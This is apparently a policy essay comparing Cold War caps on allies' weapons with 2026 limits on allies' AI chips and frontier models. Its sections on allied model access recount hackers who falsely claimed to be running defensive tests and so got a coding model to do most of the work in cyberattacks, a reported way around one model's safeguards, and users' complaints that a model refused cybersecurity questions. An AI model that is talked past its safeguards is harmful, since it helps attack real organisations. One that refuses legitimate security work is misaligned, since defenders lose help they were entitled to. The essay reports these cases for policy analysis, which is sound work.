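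A patron could also share control through a mutual veto, under which a large training run could start only after several governments had signed the request with their own digital keys. The ally could not train a dangerous model alone, and neither could the patron if its own chips were under the same arrangement. If every government must sign, a single slow or hostile one can block everyone's large training runs. If a majority is enough, the others can outvote the patron, so it loses its veto over its ally.

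Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use.

| Method | What it would tell or let the patron do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **On-site inspection** | Count the chips in a building | Usable now |
| **Cutting off cloud customers** | End a user's access to rented chips | Usable now |
| **Location checks by software** | Detect chips that have left the country | Near-term |
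| **Counters on the chip** | Measure how much computing it has done | Needs research and development |
| **Expiring licences and off-switches** | Disable the chip from a distance | Needs research and development |
| **Approval by several governments** | Prevent any one government from starting a large run alone | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Chips that countries had already bought would still lack them. So a patron that wanted a hardware-enforced cap on an ally in 2026 would have to rely on counting chips, checking their location and using its influence over cloud companies.

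Governments may refuse the stronger controls even when engineers can build them. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because many states would not give another government so much power over them. That autumn, a speed limit appeared on Ukraine's satellite terminals, and nobody would admit to ordering it. Ukraine's experience gives allies good reason to want to know exactly who can switch off their chips and under what conditions.

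Renting computing power to an ally instead of selling it chips avoids most of the engineering needed to limit chips the ally owns. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage remote access, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres that are easier to track. If those data centres are in the patron's territory, the patron can cut the ally off at any time. This makes the limit easy to enforce but gives the ally a strong reason to want its own chips.

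### A ceiling that allows more each year

A fixed limit on computing power becomes looser as programmers get more from the same chips, whereas a 180-kilometre limit on a missile's range meant nearly the same thing in 1999 as in 1979. Ansari counts these efficiency gains among the main threats to governing AI through computing power. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply in recent years.

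A TPP ceiling does not loosen as fast as costs fall, because costs can fall without a drop in training compute, the total computing used to create a model. Part of the fall may come from cheaper chips and lower prices, which do not help a country already at its ceiling. Using a model can also become cheaper when training does not, because a small model that costs little to use may have needed a lot of computing to train. Better software does loosen the ceiling, because TPP measures only the hardware.

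A fixed ceiling can become looser in one sense and tighter in another. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. If the ceiling at first allows a training run half the size of the leading one, then:

| Years after the ceiling is set | What a run under the ceiling achieves, measured in first-year computing | Its size compared with the leading run |
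|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 9 | about 3% |

After two years, the capped country can build a model that would have needed nine times its cap at the start, but it is much further behind the leaders. Whether the cap still works depends on what the patron fears. The cap is now stricter than necessary if the fear is that the ally will overtake its rivals, but if the patron fears a fixed ability, such as breaking into a power grid's computers, the ally may now have it while staying within the cap.

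The Diffusion Rule's schedule was designed for the first of these worries, so it raised the company allowances each year to keep pace with the leaders. A patron with the second worry would have to lower its ceiling every year, which would mean asking an ally to give up chips it had already bought or to accept a control on how it used them.

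## Limits on allied access to frontier AI models in 2026

The chip rules limited what partner countries could build, and in 2026 the United States also began to limit which finished models they could use. In June, an order aimed at foreign users took two frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) offline everywhere. American officials worried about these models' ability to find flaws in software.

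### One flaw, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 100-character password but accept 200 characters, so the extra characters overwrite whatever is next in memory. Attackers and defenders both start by reading the code, finding the mistake and testing whether it gives them control. The defender then writes a fix, while the attacker writes a program that exploits the mistake.

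A request for help with the early steps therefore reveals little about its purpose. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic, an American AI company, disclosed in November 2025. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Anthropic's coding model that they were running defensive tests. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. In July 2025, Google's AI system had found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in the widely used database program SQLite in time for it to be fixed.

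Cutting an ally off from such a model weakens its defences as well as its ability to attack, much as withholding long-range missiles can leave an ally unable to destroy the launchers that threaten it. The defender also has more work to do, because it must fix a flaw on every machine and an attacker can exploit any one it misses.

### The order of 12 June

At first, Anthropic decided who could use its strongest model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about the model. Only Germany's confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body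 that evaluates advanced models, had already tested it.

The US government soon began to influence access too. Three Japanese banks reportedly got access in May after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. In late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, but told the European Commission that it needed US government permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*.

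In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a smaller group. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing either model to any foreign national without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

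The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, but a researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also reviewed the findings and concluded that the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". The government may have had other reasons for its decision, since the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* mentions reports that unauthorised people had also accessed the restricted models.

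American officials did not say they feared that an ally would use the models to attack someone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied partly on its power over emerging technologies and partly on a rule meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this rule is a poor fit for an order against all foreigners.

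Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export. A foreign user receives the model's answers but not its weights or code, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had issued opinions that remote use of software was not an export. It could now argue that a rival might use a large number of the answers to train a copy of the model. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

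Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too. But this was little comfort to allies, because the order, though prompted by fear of China, cut them off as completely as one aimed at them would have.

### Who got the models back

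Americans regained the less restricted model first. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced that the government had approved its use by American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Woodward and Rogoyski say it returned to users abroad on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

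Foreign institutions had to wait longer for Mythos. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that when NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July, President Trump's government was deciding which allies could use the models best at finding flaws, though the official agenda barely touched on the subject. ENISA had begun testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic offered access. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

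Britain, which had had the best access of any ally, lost some of it that month. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The institute wrote in a letter that September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

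The White House reversed its request in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

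Britain had regained the right to examine new models before their release, but this is more limited than being able to use them to defend hospitals and power stations. Operational access is also valuable, since officials in two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

Australia's security agencies were also barred from Mythos at first. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, called for priority access to the best American models for Australia and the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of English-speaking countries. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* adds that Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location for training its models. That would put important computers on an ally's soil but would not by itself give Australia any right to use the models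 trained there.

### Allies look for other suppliers

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the June order showed the dangers of relying on American models. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Both leaders also had a domestic AI industry to promote, but the order had just demonstrated the risk they described.

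European banks were already talking to Mistral, a French AI company, about a model for cybersecurity. The EU had also got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber in May. A second American supplier protects an ally if the first goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but not if the US government objects to both. At the government's request, another American developer released its new models on 26 June first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

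Most national AI programmes began before the order, but the order gave their supporters a new argument. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, including four or five computing centres of about 100,000 processors each. Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion on data centres, and India is supporting models trained on its own languages. A group of British companies is building a national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol.

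These programmes still rely heavily on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that about 70 per cent of the national projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that moves its work from an American cloud company to its own data centre no longer depends on that company, but it still depends on American suppliers if the data centre uses American chips.

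### What a dependent ally can do

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, wrote their August 2026 paper for countries with no frontier developer of their own. They argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. An ally without the models may face attackers who have them, because criminals can open ordinary accounts under false pretences or run models whose weights are public. An export order reliably stops a law-abiding ministry from using the models but does little to stop these criminals.

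They expect the exposure to grow as the models improve, though they do not claim that the danger is already acute. Most successful break-ins still exploit old passwords and missing updates, which a government can fix without a frontier model. But in tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model of 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65.

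Building a frontier model domestically would remove the dependence, but almost no country can keep up with the rising cost. According to figures the paper cites, the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about five megawatts for Isambard-AI.

As under a fixed chip ceiling, better methods let a small computer catch up with old models but not with new ones. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. Suppose that Britain has a thirtieth of the computing power of a leading developer and trains for the same length of time. It then has to wait for the requirement to fall by a factor of 30:

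wait = 8 months × log₂(30) ≈ 8 × 4.9 ≈ 39 months

The logarithm gives the number of halvings. New chips would shorten the wait, and so would faster progress than in the years covered by that estimate. The estimate comes from research published in 2024.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a layered strategy, in which a country secures the best access it can get and prepares in case it loses that access. The table lists the parts they think a small state can afford.

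| Measure | Rough cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Run open or licensed models on computers at home** | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government withdraws a model |
| **Control national data and keep the legal power to audit AI systems** | Modest | Foreigners can see sensitive information |
| **Adapt open models to local languages and needs** | Under $10 million a model | Companies neglect a small market |
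| **Train specialists and test models independently** | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials cannot judge or use what they buy |

They also want allied governments to negotiate guarantees like those that cover energy and weapons supplies. The United States would publish its grounds for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt their essential defenders and offer some remedy if it cut allies off. Organisations would use at least two independent suppliers, keep another model in reserve and practise switching to it. Small countries would share the cost of computers with their neighbours.

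The guarantees look like the weakest layer. Consultation takes time, but in June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves recall that the United States degraded the civilian GPS satellite navigation signal for years, until 2000, and kept the power to deny it afterwards. Europe built its own navigation satellites despite decades of alliance. Building its own AI model would not give an ally the same lasting independence, because a navigation satellite works for years while a model can fall behind in months.

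An American ally that followed their advice on suppliers might also lose the access it was trying to protect. They would prefer the two suppliers to come under different governments, which in practice means one American and one Chinese supplier. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had to accept limits on its technology cooperation with China to get American chips.

One objection to this argument is that June was an aberration that the government largely corrected within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it. The White House's request about British testers, which the press reported in September, supports their view. Lobbying reversed the request within weeks, which suggests that an ally's access now depends partly on how well its ministers argue.

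### How far Kimi K3 can replace a closed model

The reserve model in this strategy is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Such models are the main substitute for an ally that loses access to a closed model, which is available only through the developer or its cloud partners.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint test of the model's cyber skills within a week. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

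| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws turned into full control of a browser's V8 engine, out of 41** | 0 | 20 on average |
| **Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network** | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| **Complete attacks on that network, in ten attempts** | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the browser test, the highest of any open-weight model to date, compared with 24 per cent for its predecessor. It also carried out one complete attack on the network, which only closed models had done before. However, the network was weakly defended, and the browser result rests on a single set of 41 tasks. In June the Council on Foreign Relations cited estimates that China's leading models trailed America's best by three to eight months.

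These scores probably exaggerate what most allies would lose by switching. The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers cannot do that. When Fable 5 came out, users complained that it refused cybersecurity questions and sent them to a weaker model. A foreign agency with access to Fable but not Mythos might therefore get more help with some security work from Kimi K3, despite its lower scores. The gap in scores matters most to an agency that would otherwise have Mythos.

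A government that downloads the weights also needs chips to run the model. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips, and a government would need many more to serve all its departments. Another government could also interfere with future downloads. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued publicly that defenders needed open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. China could also decide not to release its next generation of models abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise allies to store the weights themselves instead of relying on someone else's website.

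A patron that cuts off a closed model to restrain an ally may leave the ally using a somewhat weaker model without outside supervision. Anthropic kept records of how customers used Fable for 30 days so that it could detect and stop abuse. Nobody outside the ally's government can monitor a model that runs on the ally's own computers, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

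### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company can also limit how an ally uses its services without a government order. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

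Microsoft left its other Israeli contracts in place, including those for cybersecurity, and so withdrew help for one purpose without weakening the country's defences against hackers. This is much easier when the services are separate than when a single model serves both purposes.

The case also shows that a supplier may know little about how customers use its services. Smith said Microsoft had looked only at its own business records, to respect the privacy of its customers' files. He credited the Guardian's reporting with helping the review. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's servers. Storage is easy to buy elsewhere, so the limit probably inconvenienced the unit more than it restrained it. As with Starlink near Crimea, no government is known to have asked for the limit.

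### A partnership modelled on the F-35

Allies might have less reason to seek substitutes if they owned part of the frontier project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States develop frontier AI jointly with its allies and the leading Western companies. The model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and a group of partner countries. Partners share the costs and are grouped into three tiers, which reflect how much they contribute, what technology they receive, whether their companies can bid for work and how early they get aircraft.

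In the AI version, governments and companies would pay for computing clusters and carry out the largest training runs there, under heavy security. Belfield expects that by 2030 such a cluster could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Canada, France and the Scandinavian countries might host some of the computers because they have cheap or plentiful electricity.

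Belfield compares this partnership with a purely American project and with leaving frontier AI to private companies. Belfield ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, because several elected governments would share the decisions. It ranks second to a national project on security, since more people could leak its secrets, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, offered as a contribution to an open debate.

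The United States would have a reason to agree because it needs what its allies make. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. If Washington shut its allies out, they could in theory pool these strengths in their own project. Belfield considers this a poor second best, partly because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American protection against China and could not easily defy Washington.

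Once allies had put their money, chips and engineers into the joint clusters, few would have enough left to train a rival frontier model alone. They would have accepted that limit in return for a share of the results, much as West Germany accepted its limits in return for a place in NATO. Partners in the lower access tiers would still have to wait, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the first week can exploit it before those partners get access.

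A partner could also be expelled. Turkey helped to develop the F-35 and its companies made parts for it, but the United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, and Turkey never received its jets. An ally that gave up its own AI programme to join a partnership would have even fewer alternatives if expelled, unless the agreement let it keep the models it had helped to pay for.

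A partner with a copy of the finished model's weights on its own computers could use the model for an attack of its own without asking anyone. If it could reach the model only through the joint clusters, whoever ran them could monitor its requests and refuse them, including requests for help in an emergency. An agreement could guarantee each partner the right to defensive use, but somebody would still have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether a request to find flaws in a foreign network was defensive.

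## What the cases share, where they differ, and what carries over to AI

The table below compares the seven military cases with the two AI cases. The last column shows whether the ally used force without its patron's consent.

| Case | What the patron limited | How it enforced the limit | What it supplied instead | How long the limit lasted | What ended or loosened it | Force without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
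| **South Korea, 1948–60** | Tanks and combat aircraft, then shells and fuel | Refusals, then small deliveries and American command | Light arms, then troops, a treaty and aid | About two years, then about 18 months | The North's invasion, then the departure of American divisions | Only to free prisoners in 1953 |
| **Taiwan** | Attacks on the mainland, and the ships and aircraft for them | A promise to seek consent, and refusals | A treaty until 1980, and defensive arms | 25 years for the promise; the arms limit continues in looser form | The end of the treaty, and China's growing strength | No large attack |
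| **West Germany** | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; missiles, bombers and large warships | Inspectors, allied votes, and locks on American warheads | Allied troops and a part in NATO's nuclear plans | Up to 30 years for conventional arms; the rest continues | Allied votes | No |
| **Egypt** | Long-range bombers and missiles | Refusals and delays | Air defences, some with Soviet crews | About five years | Egypt's expulsion of Soviet advisers | Attacked in 1973, after Moscow had helped it prepare |
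| **South Korean missiles** | Range and warhead weight | Secret guidelines, inspections and control of parts | Missile technology and American air power | 42 years | Four revisions as the North's arsenal grew | No |
| **Israel** | The heaviest bunker-buster and its bomber | Refusals | Smaller bombs, missile defence and, from 2025, American strikes | Since 2011, and continuing | Nothing so far | Attacked Iran in 2025; American consent unclear |
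| **Ukraine** | Missile range and targets in Russia, later drone speed | Refusals, altered launchers, control of target data | Shorter-range arms and intelligence | About two years before the first permission to hit Russia | Russian advances and Ukraine's own drones | Yes, repeatedly |
| **AI chips** | National computing power, later rentals to Chinese firms | Export licences | Online use of American models | The ceilings never took effect; the 2026 rule continues | Protests from allies and industry | Not tested |
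| **Frontier models** | Foreign use of two American models | A licence order to the developer | Nothing at first | Under three weeks for one, over three months for some users of the other | Exemptions and lobbying | Not tested |

A limit can last without doing any good. South Korea still had no tanks when North Korean tanks crossed the border, and Israel went to war without the heaviest American bomb and still does not have it.

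### Why some limits lasted for decades

A limit might last because the threat to the ally stays steady, the patron does the missing weapon's job itself, the ally agrees to the limit, or the ally finds the weapon hard to replace. The next table applies these four reasons to eight of the military limits, starting with the longest-lasting. The entries are judgements, and several are close calls.

| Limit | Lasted | Steady threat? | Patron did the job? | Ally agreed? | Hard to replace? |
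|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korean missile range** | 42 years | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **West German missiles and ships** | Up to 30 years | Roughly | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Taiwan's promise to seek consent, and the missing landing ships** | 25 years | Roughly | Yes, in defence | Yes | Yes |
| **Israel's heaviest bomb** | 15 years so far | No | Eventually | No | Yes |
| **Egypt's bombers** | About 5 years | Roughly | Partly | No | Yes |
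| **Ukraine's strikes on Russia** | About 2 years | No | No | Reluctantly | No |
| **South Korea's tanks and fighters** | About 2 years | No | No | At first | Yes |
| **South Korea's shells and fuel** | About 18 months | Roughly | Yes | No | Yes |

A steady threat explains the least about why caps hold. The limit on South Korea's missiles survived six North Korean nuclear tests because Seoul and Washington kept raising the limit. Egypt faced a steadier threat, with its Israeli front fairly quiet from August 1970, yet the Soviet limit gave way within three years. A patron doesn't have to revise the cap when the threat is steady, but a cap can also hold under a changing threat if the patron is willing to revise it.

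It matters more whether the patron does the job the missing weapon would have done. American aircraft could hit targets that South Korean missiles could not reach, and American warheads took the place of German ones. The rationing of Rhee's shells fits this pattern badly, since American divisions were helping to hold the front, although those divisions were going home and their help was temporary. Egypt is also an awkward case, because Soviet crews defended its cities but Moscow did not offer to retake Sinai. A patron can much more easily defend an ally than fight a war of reconquest that it opposes.

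Israel is the clearest exception to the idea that a lasting limit needs the ally's consent, because it never agreed to go without the big bomb. Consent proved unreliable in South Korea and Taiwan. Rhee accepted in April 1949 that his forces would be strong enough, and Taiwan broke its 1976 promise not to reprocess nuclear fuel. Consent may partly result from the limit's terms, since governments more readily sign terms they can live with.

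For the cases at the top of the table, the difficulty of replacing a weapon is a poor predictor of whether a cap holds. West Germany had the shipyards and engineers to build most of what it gave up, and South Korea had Russian technology and its own cruise missiles, but neither could have replaced the United States. *If we don't sell it, someone else will*, a 2023 brief by the Stimson Center, helps to explain why such countries comply. A weapon from a new supplier needs new spare parts, training and maintenance, and the old supplier may stop servicing what it has already sold. That disruption is most dangerous for a country that expects an attack soon. Refusing such a country one item is also less likely to drive it to another supplier than a general embargo.

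In the three longest-lasting limits, the ally agreed to the limit and its patron provided the capability the ally lacked. None of the other five clearly met both conditions. The limit denying Israel a 14-tonne bomb has lasted without Israel's agreement because hardly any country could build both the bomb and a stealth bomber to carry it. The pattern is somewhat suspect because it comes from eight limits whose outcomes were already known. The allies in the three longest-lasting cases also all relied on American protection during the Cold War, with American forces on their soil or close by, which may have mattered more than any factor in the table.

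### Turkey and Cyprus

Turkey is not one of the cases compared here, so it can be used to check the comparison. Cyprus became independent in 1960, with a population about 77 per cent Greek and 20 per cent Turkish. Under a treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its constitution, and each reserved the right to act alone to restore the constitution if they could not act together. Fighting between the two communities began in December 1963. By June 1964 Turkey's prime minister, İsmet İnönü, was preparing to land troops.

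President Johnson wrote to Prime Minister İnönü on 5 June to stop the Turkish landing. *President Johnson and Prime Minister Inonu* (1966) reproduces the exchange. Johnson warned that NATO's members had not considered whether they would have to protect Turkey if the landing brought in the Soviet Union. He also cited a 1947 agreement under which Turkey needed American consent to use American military aid for a new purpose, and he refused that consent. İnönü postponed the landing but called the letter disappointing. He replied that Turkey had thought intervention necessary four times since December and had kept Washington informed.

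The refusal applied to nearly everything Turkey would have fought with, because the United States provided 90 per cent of the Turkish forces' equipment, according to *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a chapter of the OSD Historical Office's official history of the Pentagon. A rule that covers that much of an army's equipment amounts to a veto over the government's decision to go to war.

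Johnson's letter probably gets too much credit for preventing a Turkish invasion. Turkey lacked the landing ships and trained staff to invade, and the Marine Corps University's *Phase Line Attila* suggests that the letter saved Turkey from a possible debacle. The letter also did not stop all unilateral force. On 8 August, 34 Turkish jets, almost certainly American-made, attacked Greek Cypriot forces that were besieging a Turkish Cypriot enclave on the coast.

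The United States then refused to give or sell Turkey landing craft, so Turkish shipyards built 27 in two years. Turkey bought two larger ones from Britain and a transport ship from Denmark in 1967. In 1972 it bought two minelayers from Germany that had originally been American landing ships, and converted them back. Its yards finished another 12 landing craft before the summer of 1974. Sertel (2022), in *Kıbrıs Barış Harekâtı Öncesinde Türk Donanma Filosunun Modernleştirilmesi (1968-1974)*, reports that for every 100 foreign items in its inventory, the Turkish navy had 11 domestic ones in 1963 and 66 by the time of the invasion. In those years the United States still sold the navy old warships, even though it withheld landing craft.

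Turkey again planned to invade Cyprus in November 1967, after Greek Cypriot forces overran another enclave. The Americans brokered a deal in which Greece withdrew most of the troops it had on the island above the treaty limit. The deal met one of Turkey's main demands without a landing, which was the closest Washington came to doing what Turkey wanted its army to do. A few fairly quiet years followed.

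On 15 July 1974, officers loyal to Greece's military government overthrew the president of Cyprus and installed a man who wanted union with Greece. Turkey landed troops five days later and eventually occupied nearly 40 per cent of the island. A Turkish diplomat later said that American leverage had been minimal in 1974, unlike in 1964 and 1967.

Congress stopped arms supplies to Turkey from 5 February 1975. The embargo did little to ease the tension in Cyprus, according to the Byrd Center's *The Turkish Arms Embargo Part I*, and Turkish troops are still there. Turkey responded to the embargo by taking control of American installations on its territory and letting only NATO work continue (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The United States had 26 surveillance stations in Turkey to monitor Soviet missile tests and the Soviet fleet in the Black Sea. In July 1978 the Senate voted 57 to 42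 to end the embargo, according to the Byrd Center's *Turkish Arms Embargo Part II*.

Turkey fits the pattern fairly well. It had accepted a general condition on American arms in 1947 but never agreed to leave Cyprus alone, and the United States protected the Turkish Cypriots only by mediating in each crisis. Landing craft were also easy to build. The ten-year delay before the invasion fits less well. A shortage of ships can explain the first few years, but by 1967 Turkey had a landing fleet and still held back, which suggests that the deal with Greece and the fear of facing the Soviet Union alone mattered more by then.

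### Would these allies have stayed quiet anyway?

If allies rarely drag their patrons into war, a capped ally's staying out of trouble is weak evidence that the cap worked. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, looked at American military conflicts since 1948 and found only five in which an alliance even appeared to have pulled the United States in: two crises over Taiwan, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. In each he found other important causes, or limits on what the United States did for its allies. Kim (2011), in *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*, reached a similar view. Kim uses "entanglement" for any case in which an alliance drags a state into a war, and "entrapment" only when the ally's aggressive behaviour is what does so.

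An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an ally without a cap would have a 10 per cent chance of attacking alone in any decade. It would then stay quiet for four decades with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Someone who began with even odds that a cap was completely effective should, after 40 quiet years, raise the estimate only to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.66) ≈ 60 per cent

If the ally has a 50 per cent chance of attacking within 18 months, 18 months without an attack are enough to raise the estimate to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 67 per cent. Eighteen months without an attack by someone like Rhee can therefore be better evidence than the 42 years of South Korea's missile limits. But this is evidence for all the restraints on Rhee together, including the American command and the warnings to his generals.

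Beckley's finding has its own weaknesses. Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, points out that Beckley started with 188 disputes and closely examined only the 18 that looked like entanglement, which belonged to five conflicts. American officials argued for fighting in Korea in 1950 to keep their promises to Japan and Western Europe credible, yet that war is not on his list. A dataset of American disputes also leaves out every allied war that the United States avoided.

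Beckley himself attributes some of the rarity of entrapment to treaty loopholes and to deliberate restraint of allies. In seven cases the United States broke a commitment, held an ally back from attacking someone else, or did both. If patrons prevent most entrapment in these ways, its rarity does not show that the restraints were unnecessary. The objection applies to West Germany and to South Korea after 1979, where there is little sign that the government wanted a war. It is weaker for the failures, Egypt and Turkey, which both attacked after a patron had denied them weapons, so those limits clearly did not keep the peace for good.

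### When a loyal ally pushes the limit up

*Arms for influence?* (Spindel, 2023) argues that dependence on a patron's weapons often gives the ally leverage over the patron, although it is supposed to do the opposite. Spindel calls the mechanism loyalty coercion. An ally with a good record complains that its patron is abandoning it and adds that other allies are watching. A patron worried about its reputation then sends more weapons to prove the complaint wrong.

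Taiwan did this while the United States was opening relations with China. It had offered its bases for the Vietnam War and could present itself as a faithful friend. It had been asking for a year and a half to build the F-5E fighter on the island, and Washington agreed in December 1972, after President Nixon visited Beijing. American arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, a period in which the United States broke off formal relations with it. Pakistan tried the same argument and mostly failed, because it had courted China and criticised the war in Vietnam.

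The private American records are the strongest part of this evidence. Kissinger said that the United States did not need Taiwan, but he worried about how a sudden reversal would look to other friendly countries. One quotation seems out of place, because the "Vice Premier Teng" who told Kissinger in October 1975 that Europeans doubted American promises was almost certainly Deng Xiaoping, speaking for Beijing.

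Obeying a capability cap helps an ally to loosen it, because an ally that keeps its promises for 20 years has a better claim to the next fighter jet than one that breaks them. This leverage affected which weapons Taiwan could buy, but it never won American support for an attack on the mainland. Spindel's argument therefore explains why caps on loyal allies rise over time better than it explains why some allies go to war.

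### Hosted models and downloaded ones

How far these cases apply to AI depends first on where the model runs. An ally that uses a hosted model has to keep sending requests to the developer's computers, much as Rhee's army had to keep asking for shells. An ally that downloads an open-weight model is more like a country that has already received its missiles.

| | Rationed shells | Hosted model | Delivered missiles | Downloaded model |
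|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the ally keeps after a cut-off** | A few days' supply | Only the results it already has | All the missiles | The whole model |
| **What the patron can see** | How fast the ally uses them | The requests, if the developer keeps records | Little until the ally fires | Nothing |
| **Whether use exhausts the supply** | Yes | No, but access can end at any time | Yes | No |

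A hosted model gives a patron more control than rationing did. Rhee had about three days' supplies to start a battle with, whereas an ally that loses access to a hosted model cannot use it at all. But the ally keeps whatever the model has already produced. An agency that has spent a month using the model to find flaws in a foreign network can exploit them after the cut-off, so a patron that wants to prevent an attack has to notice the preparation.

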